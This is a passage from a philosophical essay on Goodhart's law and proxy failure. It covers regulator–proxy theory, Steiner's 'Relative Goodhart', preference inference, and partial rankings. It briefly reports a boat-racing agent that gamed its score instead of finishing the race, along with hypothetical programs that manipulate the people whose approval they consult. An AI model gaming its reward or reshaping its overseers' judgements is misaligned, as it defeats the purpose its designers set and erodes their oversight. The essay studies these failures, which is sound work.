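All these results describe how two variables diverge, but the mathematics does not justify calling the divergence a failure. Suppose a hundred greenhouses each have two equally noisy sensors, A and B. If we pick the greenhouse with the highest reading on sensor A, sensor B will probably show a lower figure there. The same is true with the sensors swapped, so it would be arbitrary to say that one had failed to follow the other.

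A statistical relation sometimes breaks because control has succeeded. In a house without a thermostat, the rooms are warmer when the boiler burns more fuel. With a good thermostat, the boiler burns more on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees, so fuel use and room temperature no longer vary together. The regularity has collapsed under pressure for control purposes, as in Goodhart's wording, but the householder has the temperature she wanted. A central bank that kept incomes on a steady path by skilfully adjusting the money supply would also destroy the correlation between money and incomes. The broken regularities of the 1970s count as failures only because the banks wanted to curb inflation and prices kept rising.

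The best reply to this objection is that failure is relative to a purpose. A lock that opens with a hairpin is a bad lock. Householders and burglars agree about this, even though they want different outcomes, because both know what locks are for. In the same way, a purpose determines which variable stands in for which, and whether a given gap between them matters. Once the purpose is set, whether a proxy measure fails is a question of fact.

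The reply also explains why some measures remain good when they become targets. *goodhart as epistemologist* gives the examples of a thermostat, which measures the temperature it controls, and of the number of smallpox infections, which remains a good measure for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. In both cases the measure is almost the same as the purpose. The essay concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about rather than something one believes to be related to it.

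### Regulators, goals, proxies and agents

John and colleagues offer a general theory of this kind that uses four terms. A *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by influencing others through feedback. The *goal* is the state of the system the regulator seeks to establish. *Agents* are whatever the regulator influences, and the *proxy* is an output or property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, and the agents were the people who brought in tails.

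They think regulators can hardly avoid proxies, for three reasons. Many goals cannot be observed directly. No regulator can foresee every consequence of an agent's actions. And a regulator has to choose between agents or actions, which it can do consistently only if it can rank them.

Pressure towards failure arises when agents gain or lose by their performance on the proxy and the system is complex enough for the proxy and the goal to have partly different causes. Some actions then raise both, while others raise only one. When the Lincoln Electric company paid its typists by the keystroke, typing letters raised both the keystroke count and the amount of useful work, but tapping a single key throughout the lunch hour, as some typists apparently did, raised only the count. John and colleagues suggest that actions that raise only the proxy are often easier for the agent, so agents looking for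 ways to raise the proxy tend to find them. Competition can limit this pressure, because a firm whose internal measures stop tracking profit closely enough may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to correct them.

In this account, the agents need not be people and the regulator need not have a mind. John and colleagues describe the goals of such systems in terms of *teleonomy*, the practice in biology of describing a system as if it had a purpose because the description is useful, whether or not anyone designed the system or has the purpose in mind. Their example from the brain is addiction. The dopamine system produces a signal that is a proxy for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise this signal directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking the drug. The agents here are patterns of neural activity that compete for reinforcement, and they cannot intend to cheat.

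In evolution, the regulator may be a mother. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. John and colleagues cite an observation of 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for the offspring's quality. Marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weaker infant that has put its growth into them can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

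In markets, profit can serve as a proxy for human welfare. On the standard economic view, profit directs resources to where they do the most good, but a factory that pollutes a river can be profitable because the people downstream bear part of the cost. Economists call this a market failure, and John and colleagues class it as a proxy failure.

The theory explicitly makes the verdict depend on the choice of goal. It treats sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value, because taste receptors evolved to detect energy-rich sugars. The sweetener aspartame triggers the same receptors about 200 times more powerfully than ordinary sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks nutrition. The receptor has failed relative to the goal of finding energy, but it has served the dieter's goal of tasting something sweet without the calories. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation* and infer that one must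 attribute a specific goal to the system before calling anything a proxy failure.

### Whose goals count

The journal printed the article with twenty commentaries, several of which ask where the goals come from. One commentator, who wanted to restate the theory in terms of control engineering, observed that failure implies a mismatch between actual and desired outcomes, and asked whose desires count. An addict's dopamine system is working as it should, and a willing addict may not see any failure either. The commentator proposed replacing talk of goals with a description of two adaptive controllers, linked by a signal, each adjusting to the other. Under this proposal, one can determine which controller controls the other only from the standpoint of a larger system that contains both.

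Another commentator complained that John and colleagues had given no objective method for identifying purposes, so an investigator could invent a purpose to suit each case. The commentator borrowed a test from the philosophy of biology, under which a process is directed at a goal if reaching the goal uses the system's energy and helps maintain the closed network of causes that keeps the system going. A beating heart passes this test easily. The test seems less helpful for a bounty on rats, which does not keep any organism alive, but one can look for the bounty's purpose in the officials' letters.

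The psychologist George Ainslie suggested using time to separate real goals from mistaken ones. He argued that addictions and sensible choices work through the same reward process and differ only in how long the resulting preference lasts. A goal would then be an objective that outlasts temporary preferences. An observer can check this, but a lifelong addict with stable preferences would count as having no addiction problem. Ainslie accepts that one could tell such a case from a normal goal only by an eventual reduction in evolutionary fitness.

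Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, reply that proxy failure is always relative to a particular assignment of regulator, goal and agent, and that many disputes arise because people assume there is a single correct goal. The commentator Nonacs had argued that a peahen who chooses a mate for his tail makes no mistake, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract peahens. Braganza and colleagues call this perspective completely valid, but add that if peafowl on a neighbouring island had never developed the preference, they would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ in whether the goal belongs to the individual bird or to the population. Braganza and colleagues also grant that one can always find a goal relative to which nothing has failed.

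Braganza and colleagues reply to the commentator from control engineering that "target state" is just another name for a controller's goal. They also deny that the larger system always sets the standard. Some companies profit from products that exploit their customers' dopamine systems. The market is the larger system here, yet Braganza and colleagues think that profit should arguably give way to the individual customers' goals. This opinion is sensible, but it does not follow from the theory, which implies only that the products serve one goal and frustrate another. When asked for an objective way to identify purposes, they mostly discuss natural selection and do not propose a test of their own.

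The response also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In *open* failure the proxy was poor from the start for reasons unrelated to optimisation, whereas in *closed* failure optimisation makes it worse. The difference matters in practice because relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to do damage in a closed one. However, the classification can depend on the goal. For example, psychologists often use tests without enough evidence that the tests measure the intended trait (construct validity). Braganza and colleagues count this as an open failure if the goal is to understand the trait, but as a closed one if the goal is to communicate valid findings, because competition for space in journals favours simple scores.

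The commentators' worry is therefore fair in some cases but not in others. A government that pays for rat tails has stated its purpose, and historians can check that purpose against the record. Nobody can do this for a marsupial, because it has stated no purpose. John and colleagues write that proxies are the only tangible traces of goals in the physical world. If so, someone observing an animal has no separate access to the goal the proxy supposedly missed, and whether the proxy counts as having failed depends heavily on which description a biologist finds useful.

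### What the purpose-relative answer concedes

Anyone who has a purpose ranks outcomes by it. Someone who wants fewer rats, for example, prefers 50,000 rats to 60,000. The original claim was that broken relations are enough for a verdict of failure. Anyone who adds a purpose gives up that claim and accepts that the verdict needs a ranking, though the ranking may be rough. John and colleagues argue that a regulator who must choose consistently between any two options needs a single scale for the proxy, but they add that not every goal fits on such a scale.

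The purpose must also be independent of the proxy, a point John and colleagues make about addiction. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that because addicts take drugs, doing so must by definition reflect their preferences. If people's choices define what they want, the brain's signals of value can never mislead them, and the theory of neural proxy failure is false by assumption. John and colleagues need to assume only that choices and goals can differ.

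On this answer, the ranking still doesn't have to be correct, and the person who gives the verdict doesn't have to share it. This differs from the view that a flawed proxy departs from a true ranking. The burglar's model overfits even if nobody ought to burgle houses. Someone who thinks the French should not have been in Hanoi can agree that the tail count served their purpose badly.

Once the purpose is fixed, whether a measure serves it is a matter of fact if the purpose is fewer rats or a room at 20 degrees. This is less clear if the purpose is good education. To find out whether a test serves a ministry's purpose of good education, somebody has to judge whether pupils who can recite more and argue less are better educated, and they cannot settle that with a census. A defender of the technical view can treat the ministry's own opinion on such questions as data and ask only whether the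 test results agree with it. The standard is then still a ranking of value, though the investigator describes it without endorsing it. Manheim and Garrabrant's "true goal of the regulator" is the same kind of standard. With such a standard, the technical view is hard to distinguish from the more modest version of the ranking view.

They still differ over how purposes can be criticised. Braganza and colleagues agree with one commentator, Fernández-Dols, that some goals are ill-conceived and worth abandoning, but a purpose-relative theory can support that judgement only by appealing to a further purpose. Nearly everyone thinks that in the CAST heart-drug trial the patients' survival mattered more than the regularity of their heartbeats. Someone who holds the technical view can report this as a fact about what people want, but has no grounds for saying that they are right.

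## The view that there is no single true ranking

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI systems that learn human values, argues in his sequence of posts *Reducing Goodhart* that nobody has one true set of values, and that we can only compare one account of what people want with other accounts. The ranking view and the technical view, by contrast, both rest on the assumption that people want something definite, which a critic can find out and compare with a proxy.

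### People as physical systems

Steiner first planned to describe AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but became convinced that this framing was leading him to talk nonsense. He writes V for the true preference function and U for the proxy, which Manheim and Garrabrant call G and M respectively. If optimising any U that differs from V ends badly, then a program that learns people's values by watching them has the same problem, because whatever it learns is another U. Steiner calls this view *Absolute Goodhart*, and it makes a person's values an almost infinitely hard target.

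He rejects the assumption that V exists. A person is a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent with goals only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and it contains no explicit list of values. Anyone who wants to know what a person values has to infer it from a physical system. That requires choosing which atoms belong to the person, what state the surroundings are in, how to get from physical facts to wants, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the answer to situations the person has never met.

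Suppose a smoker buys a packet every morning but tells her doctor every spring that she wants to stop. Someone who models only her morning purchases will infer a strong preference for cigarettes, while someone who also models what she tells her doctor may infer that she prefers to stop but has a bad habit.

According to Steiner, no way of making these choices is privileged. The argument depends heavily on this premise, because having to make choices would not be a problem if one set of them were correct. He compares inferred values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within certain limits and is not meant to be fundamental. When he says that he likes dancing, he has in mind a model that divides his day into activities, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he has in mind a model of sensations that last a few seconds. Neither model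 approximates the other. He also does not think that the most detailed model would be the right one, since a complete physical description of him would imply only that he wanted whatever he did, or that he wanted to obey the laws of physics.

One reader suggested a plainer version, in which a person has many preferences that sometimes conflict. For example, someone who must decide whether to divert a runaway tram from several people towards one has a preference for saving lives and another against killing. Steiner accepted the rewording, though he imagines something like ten thousand overlapping partial descriptions rather than a few inner agents who bargain with each other. The plainer version is enough for much of his argument, because conflicting preferences without fixed weights don't produce a single ranking, even if each preference is real.

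### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot determine what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

A person can be modelled with two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

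Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy π, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The smoker's behaviour, for example, fits all of these descriptions.

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | Chooses the best option | Smokes |
| To stop | Gives in to habit | Smokes |
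| To stop | Always chooses the worst option | Smokes |
| Nothing in particular | Smokes, whatever she wants | Smokes |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each description can be extended to match everything she does. An assistant who doesn't know her reward function can't rely on a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier proof that, for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

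Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit their data, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether simplicity would pick out the sensible description. They measure it by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair of planner and reward function. Running any compatible planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into a program for an absurd pair, so such pairs are among the simplest compatible ones. In one example, the reward is one for whatever the person does and zero for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.

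We cannot even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a program that models the person, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans, the behaviour is the same and the program is longer only by the two reversals.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number seems to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. They conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People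 often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The theorem supports Steiner's claim that inference needs choices, but it does not show that there are no true values. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves refer to the "true decomposition" and the genuine human reward function. One can accept all their proofs and still believe that the smoker really wants to stop, even though no record of her behaviour could establish it.

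Their poker example suggests that one might also look at an agent's reasoning. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he will. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead to the same action. An observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she called because she judged from the cards that her chances were above half, or because she judged from Bob's behaviour that they were below half. The observer would need to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is hard to work out for a brain. Steiner makes the stronger claim that even the exact state of the brain doesn't settle the question, but the theorem about behaviour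 doesn't establish this.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think that the difficulty may be removed by assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make fairly good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning when time is short. An observer who assumes this has a reason to discount a planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and found it extremely difficult to carry out. They also thought it assumed that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they considered certainly false.

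Even if resource rationality works, it narrows the possible readings because we decide to treat people as sensible, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this as part of its appeal. Steiner can say that this is one more choice about how to model people. But it is a much better choice than assuming that the smoker always picks the worst option, and Steiner needs to explain why without treating any reading as the true one.

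### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way people deliberate. They describe a preference as a thin notion because it is only a ranking of one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer values such as honesty, beauty and health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides.

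How people weigh competing values depends on context. People buying groceries readily trade quality against cost, and a single scale may describe their choices well. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a secure country without political freedom may have no such scale. A true ranking may therefore exist for grocery choices but not for choices about how to live. The ratings that companies use to train language models mostly come from narrow questions, such as how well a response follows instructions. A rater's answers may fit a single scale even though they are weak evidence of what is good for the user overall.

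Preferences also change. Someone who believes in true values can define them as what a person would want if fully informed, which accounts for changes that come from learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences also change in other ways, as when a person takes up an art in order to come to appreciate it, or adapts to an oppressive environment. In these cases, neither the earlier nor the later preferences need be better informed, so we can't use information to determine which are the true ones.

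They still want AI systems to meet standards that suit their roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate these standards. A measure of helpfulness could then be flawed because it rewards bad assistance, even if the user has no complete ranking of outcomes. This keeps a standard of value, but one that people have to agree on instead of the individual's true preferences.

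### Competent preferences

Steiner still has to explain why some cases of Goodhart's law are easy to recognise. Trainers once gave dolphins a fish for every piece of rubbish the dolphins brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard the rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. Everyone who hears the story understands that the trainers wanted a clean pool.

To account for this, Steiner introduces *competent preferences*. A person's preference is competent if treating them as an agent who has it helps to predict their actions across a wide range of situations. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if that assumption reliably predicts their choices. If their answer changed with the wording of the question or the order in which they read the arguments, the preference would be incompetent, even if they stated it sincerely. A possible measure of competence is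 the number of bits saved in predicting behaviour by modelling the person as having the preference, minus the number of bits needed to state the model. A model that takes 50 bits to state and saves 400 would score 350.

The measure concerns prediction, so people can competently prefer something they don't usually get. Somebody who has only received one banana at a time may competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how he reacts to getting one. Assuming that the dolphin trainers wanted a clean pool predicts their behaviour far better than assuming that they wanted a pool full of small scraps. Steiner calls a preference *one-sided* when the evidence favours one side this heavily. The reward per piece was a bad proxy because it led to the violation of a one-sided competent preference.

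Steiner regards this definition as a stepping stone. Competent preferences conflict, as a desire for bacon does with a desire to stay slim, and every possible future violates some of them. Competence also doesn't measure importance, because people can be uncertain about a value they hold dear and very predictable about trifles. The definition also relies on an unexplained notion of an agent-like model. Some physically possible series of actions by Steiner would cure cancer, but he doesn't take it, so under a crude model he might appear to have a preference for cancer. He asks the reader to use common sense about which actions a model should treat as available.

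The most serious difficulty arises when people have no competent preference at all. Suppose a program learns from people's ratings of past events, then designs an event so strange that their opinion of it depends on how they are asked. They have no competent preference against the event, yet something may still seem to have gone wrong. Steiner concedes that one-sided competent preferences do not easily capture what people find bad about programs that learn this way. His explanation is that people also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how others infer their preferences and settle conflicts between them. People already apply meta-preferences when they classify some of their own behaviour as bias or addiction rather than as an expression of what they want.

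### Relative Goodhart

The revised law, which Steiner calls *Relative Goodhart*, replaces the proxy with "one model" and the true values with "other models", especially those that people find obvious when they discuss a case. The old arguments about how a proxy diverges from V become arguments about how optimising for one set of inferred values makes it diverge from other sets. People can inspect every model in the comparison, so it no longer involves anything unknowable.

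Steiner lists three kinds of bad behaviour that this view makes easier to see. One is that a program may model people in ways that go against their meta-preferences. For example, it might learn that "good" means whatever makes people click a like button. This could predict clicks better than a model of fallible people with beliefs and desires, but it doesn't distinguish between something being good and people clicking on it.

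A program may also settle people's conflicts in ways they dislike. Steiner enjoys both dancing and sugar, and he would object to a program that kept him at home eating sugar all day. In his subtler example, a program settles every evenly balanced moral question in favour of whichever answer produces more paperclips. No single decision need be wrong, because the considerations on each side were equal. The fault lies in the method, and a critic who compared the outcomes one at a time with a true ranking might never find it.

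The remaining kind of bad behaviour is to push the world into states where the models disagree, or where it no longer makes sense to model people as having preferences. Suppose that ten models of a person's taste in food rate an unusual meal out of ten. Nine of them give it 2, and the other gives it 1,000. The average is 101.8, far more than any ordinary meal can score. If exactly one model were true, and each were equally likely to be it, the average would be the right estimate and the person should order the meal. Steiner thinks that the rating of 1,000 shows only that the meal lies outside the range where these models are useful. He also thinks that the notion of human preference breaks down in the strange states where the models diverge, and he denies that an indescribable paradise is hidden among them.

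### The regress of proxies

The blogger nostalgebraist noticed a related problem when trying to explain why Goodhart's law matters. To persuade a sceptic, one has to say that optimising the measure makes the results worse, but the standard for judging results has Goodhart problems too. *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020) opened a discussion of nostalgebraist's post on the forum LessWrong, where Abram Demski said that anyone who writes down a "true goal" next to a "proxy" has probably written down two proxies of differing quality.

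For example, if the school that values reading at 4 and arithmetic at 3 adopted those weights as its official definition of good teaching, it would soon discover that they leave out kindness.

Another participant, Brendan Long, objected that a goal can be well defined even if it is impossible to measure. In his example, he supports a charity that promises to reduce the official count of COVID-19 cases, and the charity spends the money bribing people not to report them. He wants fewer actual cases, achieved by methods he would approve of. Kaj_Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that following this chain far enough is likely to lead to a goal that is not well defined.

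Long is right that a goal may exist even if it is hard to write down. Demski's remark about proxies of "differing quality" raises the question of what makes one proxy better than another. The answer need not be closeness to a true goal, though the phrase suggests it. People who see two definitions of good teaching applied to a real classroom may be able to say which is better without having a third definition in mind. Still, the regress shows only that every *written* standard is open to criticism, so Kaj_Sotala's suggestion that the chain ends in something vague remains a plausible guess about human goals.

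In the discussion, David Manheim, co-author of the paper that assumes a "true goal" G, agreed that true goals are often unclear and may be incoherent. He described a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. No rule for choosing a purchase will make the child happy. Manheim said this is not really a case of Goodhart's law, because the child has not yet decided what to want. His comment limits his own formal work to cases where there is a coherent goal, since otherwise there is no G to depart from.

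A participant writing as Dagon suspected that nobody can distinguish an incoherent goal from an extremely complicated one. A function with billions of terms could fit any pattern of choices, including the child's. Demski agreed that the distinction becomes meaningless at the boundaries if we look only at behaviour, but pointed out that people judge one another's values by more than behaviour.

### Goals with no single translation

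The psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2024) raises a different problem, about the goals of institutions. *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, his commentary on John and colleagues' theory, argues against classifying proxies as successes or failures at all. Most proxies, he says, are impossible translations of abstract goals with many meanings into measures that are supposed to have only one. Societies have translated justice, liberty, safety and hygiene into many different rules and numbers. In his view, the mistake is to treat one translation as definitive, and replacing the measure will not correct it.

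He makes exceptions for goals that physical tests can check, such as whether a person has died, and for goals that rules create. The rules of chess define checkmate as victory, and there is no further fact about victory that checkmate could fail to measure.

He argues that the Hanoi rat hunt failed because its goal was impossible, not because counting dead rats was a faulty proxy. French sewers in a tropical climate were a perfect home for rats. In his account, the count was one of the exploitative practices by which the French tried to build an ideal new France in Asia. He thinks the people who gamed the bounty were probably keeping everyone happy under rules that nobody could satisfy, rather than acting from amoral self-interest. In support, he cites his own experiment, in which participants could lie about a coin toss for money. They gamed the task when the instructions seemed arbitrary,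 but not when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair.

The experiment provides little evidence for this account of motives among people in Hanoi in 1902, and the penny paid for each tail is enough to explain the farms and the black market. His claim about the goal is more persuasive, but it addresses a different question. The number of live rats is a goal that a physical test can check in principle, so by his own exception the tail count could fail as a guide to it.

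According to Fernández-Dols, whether people call a proxy a success depends on a society's willingness to keep up the illusion that it has reached its goal. This is plausible as an account of how institutions survive. He points out that sincerely observing Catholic rites does not make members of the Mafia holy, yet churches last for thousands of years. But the example shows that he can recognise a bad translation of sanctity without having a correct one. An abstract goal may permit many translations and still exclude some, and a proxy based on an excluded one would have failed in the ordinary sense.

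### The impossibility argument

A reader of Steiner's first post objected that his list of choices shows only that a good description of a person's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer. The reader added that assuming that true values exist does no harm in a proof that something is impossible, because such a proof should grant the other side as much as possible. If optimising a proxy is dangerous even when there are true values to approximate, it can hardly be safer when there are none.

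This is a good defence of Absolute Goodhart as a warning, but it assumes that a single true ranking makes the task easier. In one respect, a single ranking makes the task harder, because there is only one target to hit. Steiner contrasts the vanishingly small target of the true values with the "fuzzy blob" of values one could reasonably attribute to people.

In the example of the school with two subjects, suppose that one reasonable account of what the parents want gives reading a weight of 4 and arithmetic a weight of 3, and that another reverses the weights. The school uses a test that weights both at 3.5. A teacher who takes four units of effort from reading and adds five to arithmetic raises the test score by 3.5. If the first account is true, this change is a loss of 1, and the test has failed. On the second account, it is a gain of 8. No change can raise this test score and be a loss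 on both accounts, because the test is the average of the two, and an average cannot rise when both of its parts fall. The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable therefore does not carry over if a change counts as bad only when it is a loss on every reasonable account.

That standard is lenient, and Steiner would not accept it as sufficient, since he also objects to changes that exploit disagreement between the accounts. But it shows that V is not always the most favorable assumption. Whether the danger remains without V depends on how failure is defined.

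### The standard in "ways people would reject"

Steiner told the same reader that the big question was how to talk formally about a program going wrong without assuming a unique standard. His answer uses meta-preferences, but these may be true values under another name. If a way of modelling people is bad because they would reject it, their rejection is the standard. An observer also has to infer meta-preferences from the same words and actions as all other preferences, which requires choosing another model.

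Steiner admits that the account is self-referential but finds this acceptable. He thinks people may want an AI system to reason about them in a particular way without having a deep justification for it. He also grants that the values a program learns depend on its starting point. Even the decision to learn human values rather than evolution's has to come from somewhere.

The suspicion is partly right. Steiner's verdict still depends on standards, and he needs people's objections to count for something. But meta-preferences are not a single ranking of outcomes. They can be limited in scope and can conflict, and many concern how a program reaches its decisions rather than the results. Someone may object to the tie-breaking rule about paperclips without having a view on which way the ties should go. The circularity is more worrying when a program can influence the people whose objections it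 consults, since it could teach them to approve of the way it models them.

### The obvious failures

Steiner planned to describe the bad behaviour of AI systems without comparing it with true values, but he remarks that in the most obvious cases it is hard not to sound as if one is talking about objective values. In one such case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The program learned to drive in a circle and collect the same three bonuses repeatedly. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but its score was high.

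He can still describe the case in his own terms, by saying that the best simple model of the programmers is that they wanted the boat to win and made a mistake about what their reward would produce. This description relies on our assumption that programmers make mistakes of this kind and rarely want their boats to burn. Without that assumption, the fact that they built a program that drives into walls would be evidence that they wanted it to, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows that reading too.

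Steiner grants that the assumption of true values handles such cases well, and says that Relative Goodhart looks like Absolute Goodhart only on easy problems. The CAST heart-drug trial is another easy problem, because under any sensible model the patients prefer survival to a steadier heartbeat. A believer in true values may say that the models agree because they all describe the same real preference. Steiner can reply that they agree because people built them from the same behaviour with the same shared assumptions. Both explanations give the same verdict on the drugs. The two views disagree about someone deciding whether to let a machine copy her mind by a process that destroys her brain. Steiner expects that her feelings might depend on the order in which she had read certain books. A believer in true values holds that one answer is still what she really wants, whereas Steiner thinks there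 may be no such fact.

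## How complete the ranking has to be

One comparison was enough to condemn the drugs in the CAST heart trial, because everyone agrees that dying is worse than living with extra heartbeats. This didn't require ranking every possible state of a patient's health. Other criticisms of a proxy need a more complete ranking, and how complete depends on what the critic claims.

Suppose a school's governors value literacy and curiosity, and a careful study has scored four programmes on both. The school can't afford such a study every year, so it normally relies on a test. The numbers in this example are invented.

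| Programme | Literacy | Curiosity | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| C | 55 | 40 | 90 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The test ranks C first, followed by D, B and A.

### One agreed comparison

Programme C produces 5 points less literacy than A and 20 points less curiosity. Give literacy a weight w between 0 and 1, and curiosity the remaining 1 − w. C's total minus A's is then

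−5w − 20(1 − w) = 15w − 20,

which lies between −20 and −5, so C loses at every weight. In fact the governors can do without weights here, since anyone who thinks that more of each is better must prefer A.

This comparison supports the verdict that the school chose wrongly if it picked C when A was available. It doesn't make A a good choice, and B is better on both counts. The economist Amartya Sen gives a political example in *Reason and Justice* (2016). Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery. Sen imagines that Smith would have left more room for markets afterwards than Wollstonecraft would have liked. They didn't need to agree on an ideal society to agree that ending slavery would improve the one they had.

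The same comparison shows that the test has a fault, because it ranks C above A. One reversed pair is also enough to make a proxy hackable. Showing that a measure has no faults is harder than finding one. To show that a test ranks four programmes correctly, someone has to check all six pairs, which is possible only if every pair has a correct order.

### A partial ranking

If the governors agree only that more literacy and more curiosity are better, they can rank four of the six pairs. B is better than A, and A, B and D are all better than C. They can't yet rank D against A or B. The test gets B over A right but reverses the other three settled comparisons.

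Sen calls an option *optimal*, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. B and D are both maximal, but neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other. The governors still have good reason to reject A and C, and can reasonably choose either B or D.

Sen thinks that careful reasoning can leave a ranking incomplete. He imagines a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the empty ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. However hard the man thinks, he may find neither outcome at least as good as the other, though he can rank both above the destruction of all Iraq. Sen calls such incompleteness *assertive*, and calls it *tentative* when more facts or more thought might remove it. In either case, Sen (1997) notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, people may have to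 choose before they have finished judging. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, and Sen thinks it should have eaten either one.

A partial ranking can also show that one measure is worse than another. Suppose the school's old exam ranked the programmes D, B, C, A. It reversed only A and C. The current test reverses that pair and two others, so the old exam was better as far as the settled comparisons go. A third exam might reverse only A and B. To compare it with the old one, somebody would have to decide which mistake matters more.

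Planners sometimes deliberately stop at a partial ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, but the longer transport puts the organs at more risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules and identified those that were worse than another rule on at least one count and better on none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

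This kind of ranking depends heavily on which things are valued. *The Concept of Development* (Sen, 1988) compares five countries in 1984. South Africa had the highest gross national product (GNP) per head, at $2,340, and the shortest life expectancy, at 54 years. Sri Lanka's GNP per head was $360 and its life expectancy was 70 years. If income and long life are both good in themselves, neither country beats the other on both, so a partial ranking gives no reason to say that GNP put them in the wrong order. Sen's objection to GNP is stronger because he regards income as a means to a good life, not part of it. He also grants that length of life is a very limited measure of its quality.

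It also leaves some easy cases unranked. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, because only the second includes cake, but nobody would find the choice hard. To rank such pairs, people need at least a rough idea of how much each thing matters.

### Agreement on a range of weights

Compared with B, programme D gives 10 points more literacy and 15 points less curiosity. D's total minus B's is therefore

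10w − 15(1 − w) = 25w − 15,

which is zero when w is 0.6. The test puts D above B, and this is a mistake only if literacy's weight is below 0.6.

Suppose one governor gives literacy a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.55. B leads D by 67 to 62 at the lower weight and by 67.75 to 66.5 at the higher one, and it leads at every weight in between because the gap changes steadily with w. The governors can therefore agree that the test was wrong about D and B without settling how much literacy matters. They can also rank the remaining pair, because D beats A whenever literacy's weight is above one third. This gives them a complete ranking of the four programmes: B, D, A, C.

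If the governors' weights ran from 0.5 to 0.7 instead, D would score anywhere from 2.5 points below B to 2.5 points above it. The governors would not agree on which of the two was better, but they could still agree that C was the wrong choice.

With a complete ranking, the governors can say which of any two choices was better and which programme was best. They can also count the test's mistakes. The test reverses four of the six pairs in the order B, D, A, C. But counting gives every reversal the same weight, and putting C above B is surely a worse mistake than putting D above B.

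Measuring the loss requires a numerical scale. Choosing C instead of B loses 21 points at a weight of 0.4 and 19.5 at 0.55. However much the governors disagree about the weights, C is between 19 and 25 points worse than whichever programme is best. These figures assume that ten points of curiosity are worth the same to a pupil who starts at 40 as to one who starts at 80. If the scores only rank pupils by curiosity, the point differences are meaningless, but C is still worse than A. Baker's measure of distortion also needs a numerical scale, because it concerns how much value the employer loses.

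### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason not to call B and D equally good when the weights run from 0.5 to 0.7. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls it the *small-improvement argument* and credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing it. In the example, neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better than the other as a career. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but doesn't seem to make it better than the career in philosophy. If the two careers had been exactly equal, any improvement to one would have made it the better of the two. So the original careers were not equal, even though neither was better.

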